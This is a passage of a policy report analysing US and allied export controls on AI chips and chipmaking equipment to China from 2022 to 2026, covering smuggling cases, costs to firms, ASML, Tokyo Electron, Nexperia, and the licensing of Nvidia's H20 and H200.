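In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed next to the processor. Exporters need a licence for HBM that can transfer more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of its package. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that this generally leaves an older standard, HBM2, unrestricted and restricts everything from HBM2e onwards. South Korean firms make most of the world's supply, so the control depends on the foreign direct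 product rule.

BIS did not apply this limit to memory already packaged with a processor. Chinese customers could therefore keep buying Nvidia's H20, with its 96 gigabytes of memory, while Huawei could not legally buy the same kind of memory for its own chips. The December rule thus targeted Chinese chip designers and did little to limit Nvidia's Chinese customers.

The control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) seems to have hit a weak point. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) identified HBM as the bottleneck in making Huawei's Ascend AI chips. That bottleneck may ease, since Chinese companies already make their own HBM2 and have announced plans to ship the next generation, HBM3, in 2026. China faces a separate problem in getting the machines for making memory and processors, some of which Japan and the Netherlands restricted in 2023.

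### Smuggling and the people who look for it

Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the chip controls work only if someone can check what buyers do with a chip after the sale and notice when it moves on through a third country. The rules provide no way to do either. AI servers are also easy to resell because civilian data centre operators across Asia want the same machines.

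Estimates of the number of smuggled chips are very rough. In a 2025 report for CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist put the 2024 total between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. They worked largely from reported deals and had to assume how many went unreported. The Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews in 2025 to estimate that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia processors had been smuggled in three months. Contracts are firmer evidence than assumptions, but they cover only the deals that reporters found.

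BIS has few people to check these sales. Its budget in fiscal year 2024 was about $191 million, which paid for fewer than 600 staff to handle licences, rules and enforcement for every kind of dual-use product. The CNAS report found a single export control officer responsible for all of Southeast Asia, where many of the suspected diversions took place. Congress raised the budget to $235 million for 2026.

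Most of what the public knows about smuggling methods comes from prosecutions. In November 2025, prosecutors charged two Americans and two Chinese nationals with sending Nvidia processors to China over the previous two years. The four allegedly used a Florida real estate company as a front, according to Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs*. In March 2026, prosecutors accused two Americans and a Hong Kong national of conspiring to send servers to China through a company in Thailand. Nvidia told CRN, for *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, that its checks had worked because the would-be smugglers had received no chips from Nvidia itself. Nvidia's claim does not cover chips bought from other companies that build its processors into servers.

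The largest case concerns such a company. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people connected with Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, over an alleged scheme to get servers to China through lies and concealment. On 8 December it also charged Shuwei Shao, a Chinese businessman, and linked the scheme to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) describes the case as of that day.

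Prosecutors allege that Shao financed the purchase of servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated their shipment to China. They also allege that his electronics company has ties to the Chinese military, and they value the diverted servers at more than $2.5 billion. No court has ruled on these allegations. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. Shao and a former Super Micro sales manager are fugitives.

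A former Super Micro contractor pleaded guilty in October, but the rest of the case is still allegation. Prosecutors have charged neither Megaspeed nor Super Micro. Megaspeed said in November that its business was lawful, and Super Micro blamed "three rogue individuals" and said it had refused to deal with Megaspeed since February 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress a week before the new charges that he had seen no evidence that Megaspeed diverted chips. Nvidia has since delayed a quarterly filing while it examines possible export control violations.

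If the 2.5 billion dollar figure is right, this one scheme moved goods worth 13 times BIS's 2024 budget. At an assumed price of 300,000 dollars per eight-chip server, that would be about 67,000 chips, nearly half of the CNAS middle estimate for a whole year. The number of smuggled chips may therefore lie towards the upper end of the CNAS range. However, investigators found the scheme, and smugglers who need front companies and false paperwork pay more and get less reliable deliveries than ordinary customers.

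### What the controls cost American firms

The most careful study of costs is *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper by Matteo Crosignani and three co-authors. It compares American companies that supplied Chinese firms newly placed under export controls with similar companies that did not. Around the announcements, the suppliers' share prices fell about 2.5 percent more than overall market movements would have predicted, a combined loss of about 130 billion dollars. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell. The suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including some that the government had not targeted, and the economists found no sign that the suppliers replaced those customers with new ones in America or friendly countries.

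This is better evidence than the industry surveys of the 1980s, because investors had money at stake and the comparison group helps rule out general market movements. But the study covers controls on named Chinese companies, not the chip thresholds of 2022. A fall in share price also reflects the losses investors expected, which may have been too high. And losses to the suppliers' shareholders differ from losses to the whole economy, since a competitor or another customer may benefit.

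Judging by Nvidia's own accounts, the chip thresholds seem to have done it limited damage in their first years. Its revenue from China was about 17 billion dollars in a recent fiscal year, or 13 percent of its sales, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA rumored with even-more-cut-down H20 AI GPU for China*. In 2022 it had thought 400 million dollars a quarter was at stake, although the later figure includes products the controls never covered. Nvidia would surely have sold more to China without the rules, but a shortage of manufacturing capacity in those years kept the cost of the lost sales low. Patel, Nishball and Xie expected the H20 to prolong that shortage because it used the same scarce packaging process as Nvidia's other AI chips. The damage would be greater once supply caught up with demand, or if the government also restricted the H20, as it did for a time in 2025.

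### How far behind the controls left China

Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated the processing scores of 102 Nvidia data-centre chips and compared the best chip available in the United States with the best one Nvidia could freely export. Under the 2022 limits, the American chip would be 3.54 times as powerful. Under the stricter limits that BIS introduced in 2023 and kept in 2025, which left the H20 as the best legal export, it would be 23.6 times as powerful.

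The second figure needs some adjustment because it uses the American chip's speed at 4 bits, a format that the H20 cannot use and that few developers yet rely on for training. At 8 bits the American chip is about a third as fast, so the gap in operations per second is closer to 16 times. Buyers can also make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. Del Sozzo and colleagues found a gap in performance per dollar of only 5.16 times, which falls to about 3.4 if both chips work at 8 bits. A Chinese company could in principle match an American one by paying three to five times as much, plus the cost of the extra electricity and connections. That is a heavy burden for a company, though a state could perhaps afford it. The comparison also leaves out memory, where the H20 was strong.

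China's own production does not yet fill the gap. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated from China's capacity to make processors and HBM that its output of AI chips would be 1 to 4 percent of American output in 2025 and 1 to 2 percent in 2026. With no chip exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new computing power as China in 2026, depending on the number format. An earlier IFP paper put the figure at 31 times. These forecasts show how much a strict embargo could deny China, but no such embargo existed, since the US government went on to license large sales of AI chips to China.

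CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a much more optimistic projection for China from the research firm TrendForce, that domestic companies would supply half of the country's AI chip market in 2026. Both estimates can be right, because controls that keep foreign chips out shrink the market and give domestic makers a larger share of it, even if they make few chips by world standards.

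Chinese AI models are much closer to American ones than these hardware figures suggest. The research group Epoch AI calculated in early 2026 that since 2023 the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Epoch combined results from many benchmarks into one index and measured how long Chinese developers took to match each American score.

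Nobody knows how long that lag would have been without the controls, so it can't be used to measure how well they worked. Chinese developers trained on H800s bought legally in 2023, on smuggled chips and on chips rented in data centres abroad, and they could learn from published American research and the outputs of American models. They may also be better at matching an existing result than at serving hundreds of millions of users, which takes far more computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, who had no obvious reason to flatter American officials, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

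### Whether controls speed up Chinese innovation

Critics argue that the controls give Chinese customers a reason to buy domestic chips they would otherwise have ignored. CSIS reports that some Chinese manufacturers now prefer local suppliers as insurance against new restrictions. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Britain tried to keep textile machinery and know-how at home during the Industrial Revolution, but rivals in America and Europe obtained both. They see little evidence that a gap created by controls lasts long, and think investment in research is a better way to stay ahead.

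Supporters of the controls reply that China would pursue self-sufficiency in any case. IFP argued that even if Nvidia could sell freely, Beijing would go on subsidising its chipmakers and requiring companies to use domestic chips, so American exports would add to China's computing power without slowing its domestic industry. McGuire (2025), who had worked on export controls at the White House, told a House subcommittee that restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment were among the most powerful tools the United States had in competing with China.

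The timing supports part of this reply. According to CSIS, Chinese capacity in older types of chip grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025, and that expansion began years before the 2022 rule, so the controls cannot have started the drive for self-sufficiency. They could still have strengthened it in advanced chips. The government could already pay for factories before 2022, but the controls helped to supply customers, because a private company such as Alibaba had little reason to choose a Huawei processor while it could buy a better one from Nvidia.

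China has increased its efforts but is not yet catching up in production volume. IFP cites a forecast that SMIC would make 2.75 times as many Ascend processors in the last quarter of 2026 as in the first. Even so, according to an estimate used by Del Sozzo and colleagues, Huawei's production capacity would fall from 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2.2 percent in 2027, because Nvidia's capacity is growing faster. If the controls were speeding up Chinese innovation by more than they held back production, that percentage should be rising.

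For now, the controls restrict how many good chips China can make much more than how good a chip it can design. Nvidia's H200, released in 2024, has about 32 percent more processing power and 50 percent more memory bandwidth than Huawei's best chip of 2025. Huawei does not plan to match it before the end of 2027. Its designers would then be about three years behind Nvidia's older product line, but its factories would still be unable to make the new chip in quantities close to Nvidia's.

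## How allied governments dealt with their own firms, 2019 to 2026

China's difficulty in making advanced chips depends on the Dutch and Japanese governments as well as the American one, because its factories need machines from all three countries. The availability of foreign alternatives had weakened American controls on such machines before. *Beyond Economics and Security* (Pryor, 2016), a comparison of American, British and Japanese exports to China, cites a 2004 account of European and Japanese suppliers quickly making equipment sales that Washington had blocked or delayed.

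The American rules of October 2022 created the same opening. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research almost immediately lost the right to supply China's most advanced factories, while their Dutch and Japanese competitors could keep selling to them into the following summer. A House committee that favours stricter controls later calculated that Chinese chipmakers spent 38 billion dollars with the world's five largest toolmakers in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022.

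CoCom would once have given the allies a place to settle this. Without it, Washington had to bargain with each government separately.

### The Netherlands and ASML

The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. It is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. It also sells older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The best of these, called immersion machines, put water between the lens and the silicon to sharpen the image.

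EUV machines were already on the Wassenaar list, so ASML needed a Dutch licence to export one. The government granted a licence for a Chinese customer in 2018. Reuters reported that American officials then lobbied the Dutch for months and showed them an intelligence assessment when Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House in July 2019. The licence had just expired, and the government did not renew it. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. Because the government let the licence lapse, it never had to defend a public ban to ASML or to Beijing.

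The restrictions on DUV machines were more public. In January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an informal understanding but did not publish its terms. In March the Dutch trade minister told parliament that ASML would need licences for its newer immersion machines. The rule, which named no country, took effect in September. ASML could still ship machines under existing licences until the end of the year, although the government withdrew part of one licence shortly before then.

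ASML objected in public. Peter Wennink, its chief executive at the time, complained that the company had already given up EUV sales to China while American toolmakers earned a quarter or more of their revenue there. He also predicted that China would develop the machines itself if it could not buy them. In 2024 his successor, Christophe Fouquet, said the restrictions looked increasingly economic and were becoming harder to justify on national security grounds.

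Sales to China rose while this argument was going on. Voronoi put the increase between 2022 and 2024 at 250 percent. These figures include servicing:

| Year | ASML's sales to China (billions of euros) | Share of all ASML's sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2.9 | 14 percent |
| 2023 | 7.3 | 26 percent |
| 2024 | 10.2 | 36 percent |
| 2025 | 9.5 | 29 percent |

Chinese factories were buying the machines that the rules still allowed. Other customers had postponed orders in 2023, so ASML had the capacity to fill Chinese ones, and some buyers were probably stocking up before the next restriction. ASML's *Financial performance* reports that even in 2025 its DUV business in China was stronger than it had expected. The company made a record profit of 9.6 billion euros that year, according to The Independent's *ASML made record $11.5 billion profit in 2025 thanks to AI-driven demand*. It expected its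 business in China to fall in 2026. TrendForce reported a forecast that China would provide about 20 percent of sales, which would be 7 to 8 billion euros based on the company's January outlook.

The controls have slowed ASML's growth in China, but its sales there have so far not fallen below their 2022 level. They have also kept EUV machines from Chinese chipmakers, who have to print fine patterns in several passes on older machines, which is slower and wastes more chips. Wennink's prediction that China would build its own machines may still come true. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, though it had not yet produced working chips.

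The Dutch government did not have full control over ASML's exports. ASML makes parts of its machines in Connecticut and California, which gives Washington a legal claim over the machines. In October 2023 BIS used that claim to restrict two slightly older immersion models that the Dutch rule had left out. In September 2024 the Netherlands began to require its own licences for those models, so ASML could apply in The Hague instead of Washington, a change the company welcomed. The Dutch government regained control over licensing by adopting most of the American policy.

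*Choking on Export Controls?* (Kilcrease 2025) calls the three-country alignment a political success but notes that the Dutch and Japanese never matched every part of the American rules. Neither country, for example, barred its citizens from working in advanced Chinese factories. ASML (2025) lists the American limits on support by "US persons" among its business risks. An American engineer at ASML may therefore have to refuse a repair job that a Dutch colleague can legally do. Such gaps are part of the case for the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress on chipmaking equipment.

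### Japan and Tokyo Electron

Japan's trade ministry announced its own list in March 2023 and put it into force that July. The list covers 23 types of equipment, 11 of them for depositing thin films on silicon and the rest for steps such as cleaning, etching and lithography. It is much broader than the Dutch rule because Japanese firms make machines for many stages of production.

Japan's list names no country, and the minister said it had no particular target. Exporters can use a simplified procedure for 42 countries and regions, but China is not one of them, so each sale there needs individual approval. Because Japan restricted sales to China without naming it, Beijing had less of a formal insult to respond to.

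Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, barely opposed the rule in public and correctly predicted to investors that it would have little effect. China's share of its revenue rose from about a quarter in the year before the list to more than 40 percent in the year to March 2024. As with ASML, Chinese customers bought many tools for making older types of chip, which the controls mostly did not cover.

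The strongest reported objection from Japanese business came from Toyota, which does not make chipmaking machines. In 2024 Washington was asking Japan to tighten its export controls, including on servicing machines already in China. Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had threatened severe retaliation, and that Toyota had privately warned the Japanese government that Beijing might cut off minerals carmakers need. Olson's theory concerns the firms that a control directly restricts, but a rival country that can choose its targets for retaliation can give other firms a reason to lobby.

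In December 2024, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to more foreign-made chip equipment. It exempted equipment from Japan and the Netherlands in return for their cooperation, but not equipment from South Korea or Taiwan.

### Korean and Taiwanese plants in China

South Korea's main problem was the factories its companies had already built in China. Samsung makes around 40 percent of its flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes a similar share of its working memory (DRAM) in Wuxi. Taiwan's TSMC has a smaller plant in Nanjing that produces older kinds of processor. All three plants need a steady supply of American machines and parts, and the October 2022 rule required licences for these even when the factory's owner came from an allied country.

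Washington gave the three companies one-year authorisations within days. In October 2023 it made the Korean companies' authorisations open-ended by naming their plants "validated end-users," which let suppliers ship approved equipment without a licence for each order. TSMC received the same status in 2024. The American government had good reason to let the plants keep operating, because closing them would have disrupted the world's supply of memory and helped Chinese competitors.

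The terms worsened in August 2025, when BIS announced that it would withdraw the status at the end of the year. It presented the waivers as a loophole that put American manufacturers at a disadvantage. It said it intended to license what the plants needed to keep running, but nothing that would expand their capacity or upgrade their technology. In December it approved shipments for 2026, and the companies now depend on annual approval. Because a memory factory takes years to pay for itself, a one-year permit gives Washington considerable influence over the owner's plans.

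The Korean government and its firms both wanted the waivers, and the government used diplomacy to get them. It showed less interest in restraining the firms for America's benefit. In May 2023 China barred operators of important infrastructure from buying chips from the American company Micron. Some American politicians wanted South Korea to stop Samsung and SK Hynix from taking Micron's customers. A Korean vice minister replied that this was up to the companies.

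Taiwan has stronger reasons of its own to keep technology from China, and it has long prevented TSMC from making its most advanced chips there. Enforcement has been weaker. In 2024 researchers found a TSMC-made chip inside a Huawei AI processor. The chip had apparently been ordered through another Chinese company, and TSMC stopped supplying that company. Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its own control list only in June 2025, years after the United States had listed them.

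### Nexperia

The hardest case was Nexperia, a Dutch company that was once part of Philips. It makes cheap, simple chips that switch currents in cars and household electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020.

BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. On 30 September 2025 it published a rule extending such listings to companies at least half owned by a listed firm, which included Wingtech's subsidiary Nexperia. Baker McKenzie points out that the Dutch government acted on the same day. The economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, an emergency supply law that no minister had used since 1952.

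The Dutch government's order applied to Nexperia for a year. According to Saha (2025), the company could not move parts of its business, dismiss executives or make major strategic decisions without approval. The minister could also block or reverse decisions that threatened Nexperia's future as a European business (Government of the Netherlands, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025). Wingtech still owned the company, and ordinary production could continue.

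The Dutch government and its critics disagree about why it invoked the Goods Availability Act. *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (Government of the Netherlands, 2025) said that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, had improperly transferred assets, money and technology to a foreign entity. Caixin Global (2025) reported that the American and Dutch governments both believed Zhang had to be replaced for Nexperia to escape the American restrictions. Both accounts may be true. The Dutch ministry had been trying to get Nexperia an exemption, and its worries about transfers to China would have grown as the new rule approached.

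Separately, members of Nexperia's own board asked a Dutch court, the Enterprise Chamber, to investigate the company. In October 2025 the court suspended Zhang and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator. In February 2026 it ordered a full investigation, citing a badly handled conflict of interest and a change of strategy without internal consultation. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* says that the minister's order played no part in this decision.

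Within days of the Dutch government taking control of Nexperia, China banned exports from the company's Chinese plants and their subcontractors. Nexperia makes silicon wafers in Hamburg and Manchester but had been sending most of them to China for cutting, packaging and testing. According to S&P Global, about 80 percent of its capacity for finished products was in China, most of it at one site in Dongguan. Without those plants, the Dutch government could not get most of Nexperia's products finished.

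The carmakers Volvo and Volkswagen soon warned that factories might close, and European manufacturers had no workaround until January 2026, according to Lawfare. Modern Diplomacy's *Nexperia Chip Freeze Exposes Auto Industry’s Hidden China Dependence* (2025) listed Nissan, Honda and the German suppliers Bosch and ZF among the companies facing disruption and production cuts. A very cheap part can stop an assembly line if the manufacturer has approved no substitute.

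The United States and China, rather than the Netherlands, settled the crisis when Presidents Trump and Xi reached a trade deal in South Korea at the end of October. The United States suspended its ownership rule for a year, and China lifted its ban on 9 November. Ten days later Karremans suspended the seven-week-old Dutch order as a gesture of goodwill, after what Bruegel calls "enormous pressure from China."

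Wingtech did not get Nexperia back, because the court's measures stayed in force. The company had meanwhile split in two. Its European side stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, and its Chinese side found other suppliers. In Zhang's *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (2026), published in the state-owned China Daily, the Chinese unit's top executive said it had gone from the cutoff to mass production on larger, 12-inch wafers in under 11 months. The European side has been adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. Its interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, said in TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026) that it had benefited from customers wanting a supply chain outside China.

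Nexperia and Wingtech are now suing each other. Nexperia is claiming 2 billion dollars from Wingtech and three other defendants (Li 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). Wingtech is claiming 8 billion yuan, about 1.2 billion dollars, in Dongguan, where a court has frozen Nexperia assets worth 2.1 billion yuan. Wingtech's revenue fell 93 percent in the first nine months of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*.

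On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia and to withdraw some of its Chinese claims, or face fines of up to 300 million euros. It also let the court-appointed officials look for new investors. Wingtech told the Shanghai stock exchange that the officials had proposed leaving Wingtech with the Chinese companies and only a minority stake in the rest of the group. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the officials deny seeking to divide the group. Wingtech says that it will appeal and that the ruling has no force in China.

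The government had acted to keep Nexperia's production available to Europe in an emergency, but set off a shortage. ECFR's *When the chips are down* warned of this at the time. In the government's defence, the European factories and their technology are still in Europe, and Zhang might have moved more of the business to China if nobody had intervened. But the order gave the Chinese unit a strong reason to learn to work without Europe, which it now largely does.

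### Why the allies differ

Pryor tested several explanations using data from 1998 to 2015 on exports to China from the United States, Britain and Japan in five product groups: encryption, navigation, thermal imaging, certain chemicals and rifle sights. Four explanations are relevant to the allies' behaviour after 2019.

Governments might refuse more sales when they fear the buyer, and Pryor found some support for this. The United States and Japan, which see China as a possible military opponent, exported less of the products with the most direct military use. Britain did not show this pattern.

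**Trade.** Governments might allow more sales when their economies depend on exports or on the industry concerned. Pryor found no clear relationship with either.

A strong defence ministry might reduce sales. Pryor's interviews suggested that such bureaucratic differences matter, but the data did not show an effect. They could hardly have shown one, because each country had a single fixed score for its defence ministry's role, so the effect of that role could not be separated from the effects of everything else about the country.

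Pryor did not test whether governments hold back because they fear retaliation. The threat to Japan and the ban on Nexperia's exports suggest that this fear has become important.

The study had fewer than 500 observations and many gaps. It measured the value of trade in customs categories, some of which consist mostly of goods that need no licence, so a rise in sales doesn't necessarily mean officials became more lenient. It also left out chipmaking equipment. The results are a useful starting point but provide little evidence about ASML.

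The Dutch case fits the finding on trade quite well, because the government tightened its rules even though ASML's dependence on China more than doubled between 2022 and 2024. Military threat explains Dutch policy less well, since China is no more of a direct danger to the Netherlands than to Britain. The obvious missing factor is American pressure. Pryor deliberately chose two of Washington's closest allies, which made it hard to see how much that pressure mattered.

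Trade officials hold licensing power in all four of these governments, so its location does little to explain how they differ. It may help explain why none has given its defence ministry a right like the Pentagon's to contest individual sales, and why all have generally preferred technical lists to open statements about China.

Judging how much firms contributed to each government's restraint is partly guesswork, because the most effective lobbying is private. ASML probably influenced the timing of the Dutch rules and which models they covered, but it did not prevent them. The Dutch government was more concerned with satisfying Washington without becoming the only European country that Beijing punished. In Japan, fear of retaliation seems to have held the government back more than Tokyo Electron did. The Dutch government showed restraint over Nexperia because of pressure from Beijing and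 carmakers' need for the chips, and Wingtech's objections had little influence. South Korea was the only country where the restricted companies' interests largely set the policy. Samsung and SK Hynix could not move their Chinese factories, and the government had little reason to argue with them because it depends on the two companies for much of its export income.

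## Chip controls traded, loosened and rebuilt, 2025 to 2026

The allies had based their policies on American controls they expected to last. In 2025 the Trump administration began trading some of those controls for economic concessions. By the end of 2026 Congress was close to writing others into law.

The controls were at their widest when Trump took office in 2025. The Biden administration had added 264 Chinese companies to the Entity List in 2024, compared with about ten a year between 2014 and 2018, according to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*. It issued its most ambitious chip rule in its last week in office.

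### The AI Diffusion rule

BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 15 January 2025. It extended licensing of advanced chips to the whole world and sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely, China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost nothing, and most of the rest, including India and Switzerland, received a quota. For a typical country, the quota up to the end of 2027 was a combined processing score of 790 million, equal to roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips at about 15,800 each.

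Officials wanted to stop chips from reaching China through third countries and to keep the largest AI data centres in the United States and allied states. But the rule also restricted sales to customers who were under no suspicion, and Nvidia attacked it the day BIS announced it.

Firms had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It argued that the rule burdened companies and offended friendly governments by giving them second-class status. Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day, and Nvidia announced there that it would sell 18,000 of its newest chips to a Saudi company. Nvidia's opposition may have had little influence on the decision, since Trump already wanted to sell AI technology to the Gulf states.

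### The H20 in the trade talks

The administration was at first stricter towards China itself than Biden's had been. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20, a chip designed to fall just below the 2023 limits, needed a licence. The requirement also applied to any chip that matched the H20's memory speed or data-link speed, which the published thresholds had not covered. Nvidia said it expected to lose up to 5.5 billion dollars on unsold stock and purchase commitments.

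The two governments were fighting over tariffs at the same time. After China restricted exports of rare earths, American officials sent is-informed letters about products with much weaker links to AI or weapons. CSIS describes letters on chip design software and ethane, a raw material for plastics. Officials also suspended licences for machine tools and aviation equipment.

In June the governments agreed on a truce. China would license rare earths again, while the United States would lift its new controls and allow licensed sales of the H20. Washington also promised, at least implicitly, not to issue new export controls on China. Nvidia announced in July that officials had assured it of licences, and BIS began to issue them in August, although the H20's usefulness for AI had not changed since April.

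CSIS argues that this kind of bargaining gives allies and rivals reason to doubt that a control was ever about security. An ally that restricts its own firms at Washington's request may later see Washington trade the restriction for something else. But CSIS goes too far in saying that governments had never treated export controls as bargaining chips. Trump lifted the ban on ZTE during trade talks in 2018, and the Nixon administration loosened controls as part of détente.

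The truce broke down in September, when BIS issued the ownership rule that covered Nexperia, and resumed at the end of October. CSIS wrote in 2026 that Washington had since paused practically every export control action that might affect China.

Ordinary exporters gained little from the friendlier policy. CSIS surveyed semiconductor and information technology companies in March 2026, and 56 percent reported average licence reviews of more than 180 days. A third reported waits of more than 300 days. The regulations normally allow 90. More than half said they had lost business because of the delays. These companies had reason to complain, but the figures are still useful because companies can easily check how long their applications took. Officials hurried Nvidia's H200 applications at around the same time, so Nvidia's success seems to reflect its own access to the president more than the power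 of exporters in general.

### A government share of the sales

In August 2025 Trump said Nvidia would give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. AMD accepted similar terms for its own chip. The Export Control Reform Act forbids the government to charge a fee for considering a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. A company that must pay to receive its licence has little choice if it wants the sale, although officials could call the payment voluntary because no law obliges Nvidia to sell in China.

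Timothy Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, described the arrangement under oath on 2 December 2026. Gooding reports in *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* that Teter said Nvidia refused to pay because "there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing." Nvidia shipped few H20s under the licences and paid no share of the revenue, so a court had no payment to examine. Teter also recalled Trump asking what would happen to the business if the charge were 5, 10, 15 or 25 percent, and said Huang's role was to explain the commercial effects.

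The administration found a firmer legal basis when it approved the more powerful H200. In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25 percent import tariff on certain advanced chips, including the H200. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's AI chips, but the new licensing policy covers only shipments to China from the United States. The chips therefore enter the United States first, and the importer pays the tariff. The Constitution allows taxes on imports, though a company could argue that this tariff is in effect a tax on exports.

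Either method gives the government a financial interest in approving sales. If Chinese companies bought $1 billion worth of H200s, the tariff would raise about $250 million, slightly more than the 2026 budget of the bureau that decides on licences.

### The GAIN AI Act and the H200

The GAIN AI Act, sponsored by the Republican senator Jim Banks, would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Microsoft supported it because cloud companies would have been among the first offered the chips. In October 2025 the Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill. Sponsors like to attach measures to this bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.

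House and Senate negotiators left the GAIN AI Act out of the final text that December. Nvidia led the lobbying against the act, with White House support, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

Nvidia won a larger concession in the same weeks. *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026) draws the sequence of events from Teter's testimony and official documents. Huang met Trump at the White House on 3 December 2025, and five days later Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy the H200. The H200's processing score is almost seven times the H20's and more than three times the limit BIS set in 2022. In January 2026, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review.

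The January rule's protections for American customers resembled those in the defeated GAIN AI Act, but BIS can drop them at any time without the vote of Congress that repealing the Act would have required.

Nvidia earned much less from the decision than would be expected from the licence figures. Teter said the company had shipped relatively few H200s to China before shipments stopped. Beijing had its own reasons to discourage the purchases.

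### Who paid for the lobbying

CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* describes a campaign of nearly $10.5 million to persuade federal lawmakers to let the industry keep selling technology to China. Teter, an Nvidia executive, helped direct lobbying at the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group on whose board he had long sat. The association represents companies across the American chip industry and is funded largely by their dues, so the $10.5 million was probably the industry's money, though Teter helped decide how to use it.

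The sum equals about 0.06 percent of Nvidia's 17 billion dollars in sales from China in one recent fiscal year. At a 50 percent profit margin, a campaign of that size would pay for itself if it raised Nvidia's chance of keeping the business by an eighth of a percentage point. Other chip companies also had sales to protect. Olson's theory predicts this kind of spending.

Access may have mattered more than money. CBS's sources said Teter spoke several times a day with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Few companies could get that much contact however much they spent, and lobbying totals don't measure it.

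### Whether sales keep China dependent

Nvidia's main argument for selling to China is that it keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Most of them write their AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and would have to rewrite and retest much of it to use Huawei's chips. If they can buy Nvidia's chips, fewer will do that work, and Huawei will have less revenue and less software for its chips. Teter told Congress that Huang believed the H200 could help Nvidia compete with Huawei in China. Lutnick made a similar argument on CNBC in July 2025, saying officials wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

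Critics reply that the chips help China immediately, but the United States may never be able to use China's dependence. A Chinese company can train models on an H200 for years, and the United States cannot take the chip back. IFP's argument that Beijing would subsidise its own chipmakers anyway also applies here.

CSIS reports that when Washington restricted chip design software in 2025, Beijing moved funding to domestic software developers, and that its sense of urgency continued after Washington lifted the restrictions a few weeks later. Nvidia can fairly cite this as proof that cutting off supply encourages substitutes. But it also suggests that restoring supply does not restore dependence, because a government that has lost its supply once will prepare to lose it again. If so, the argument that sales keep China dependent was stronger before 2022 than it is for the H200.

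Selling older chips as a compromise does not solve the problem, because Chinese companies will keep using Nvidia's products only if they are clearly better than Huawei's. The chips most likely to keep those companies dependent on Nvidia would therefore also help China most.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them. A data centre in Malaysia can lawfully buy Nvidia's newest processors and rent their computing power to a laboratory in Beijing. For most of the period since 2022, American controls applied to the chips themselves but not to renting out their computing power.

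BIS restricted this practice with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that advanced chips now need a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule limits rentals by controlling chip sales. It also ended the pause that CSIS had described.

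The Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A delay of around six months would be large, given that the best Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months. However, this is a worst-case forecast, and Moonshot could reduce the delay by using domestic or smuggled chips. If the forecast is even roughly right, rented chips had been considerably weakening export controls on China.

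### The three bills

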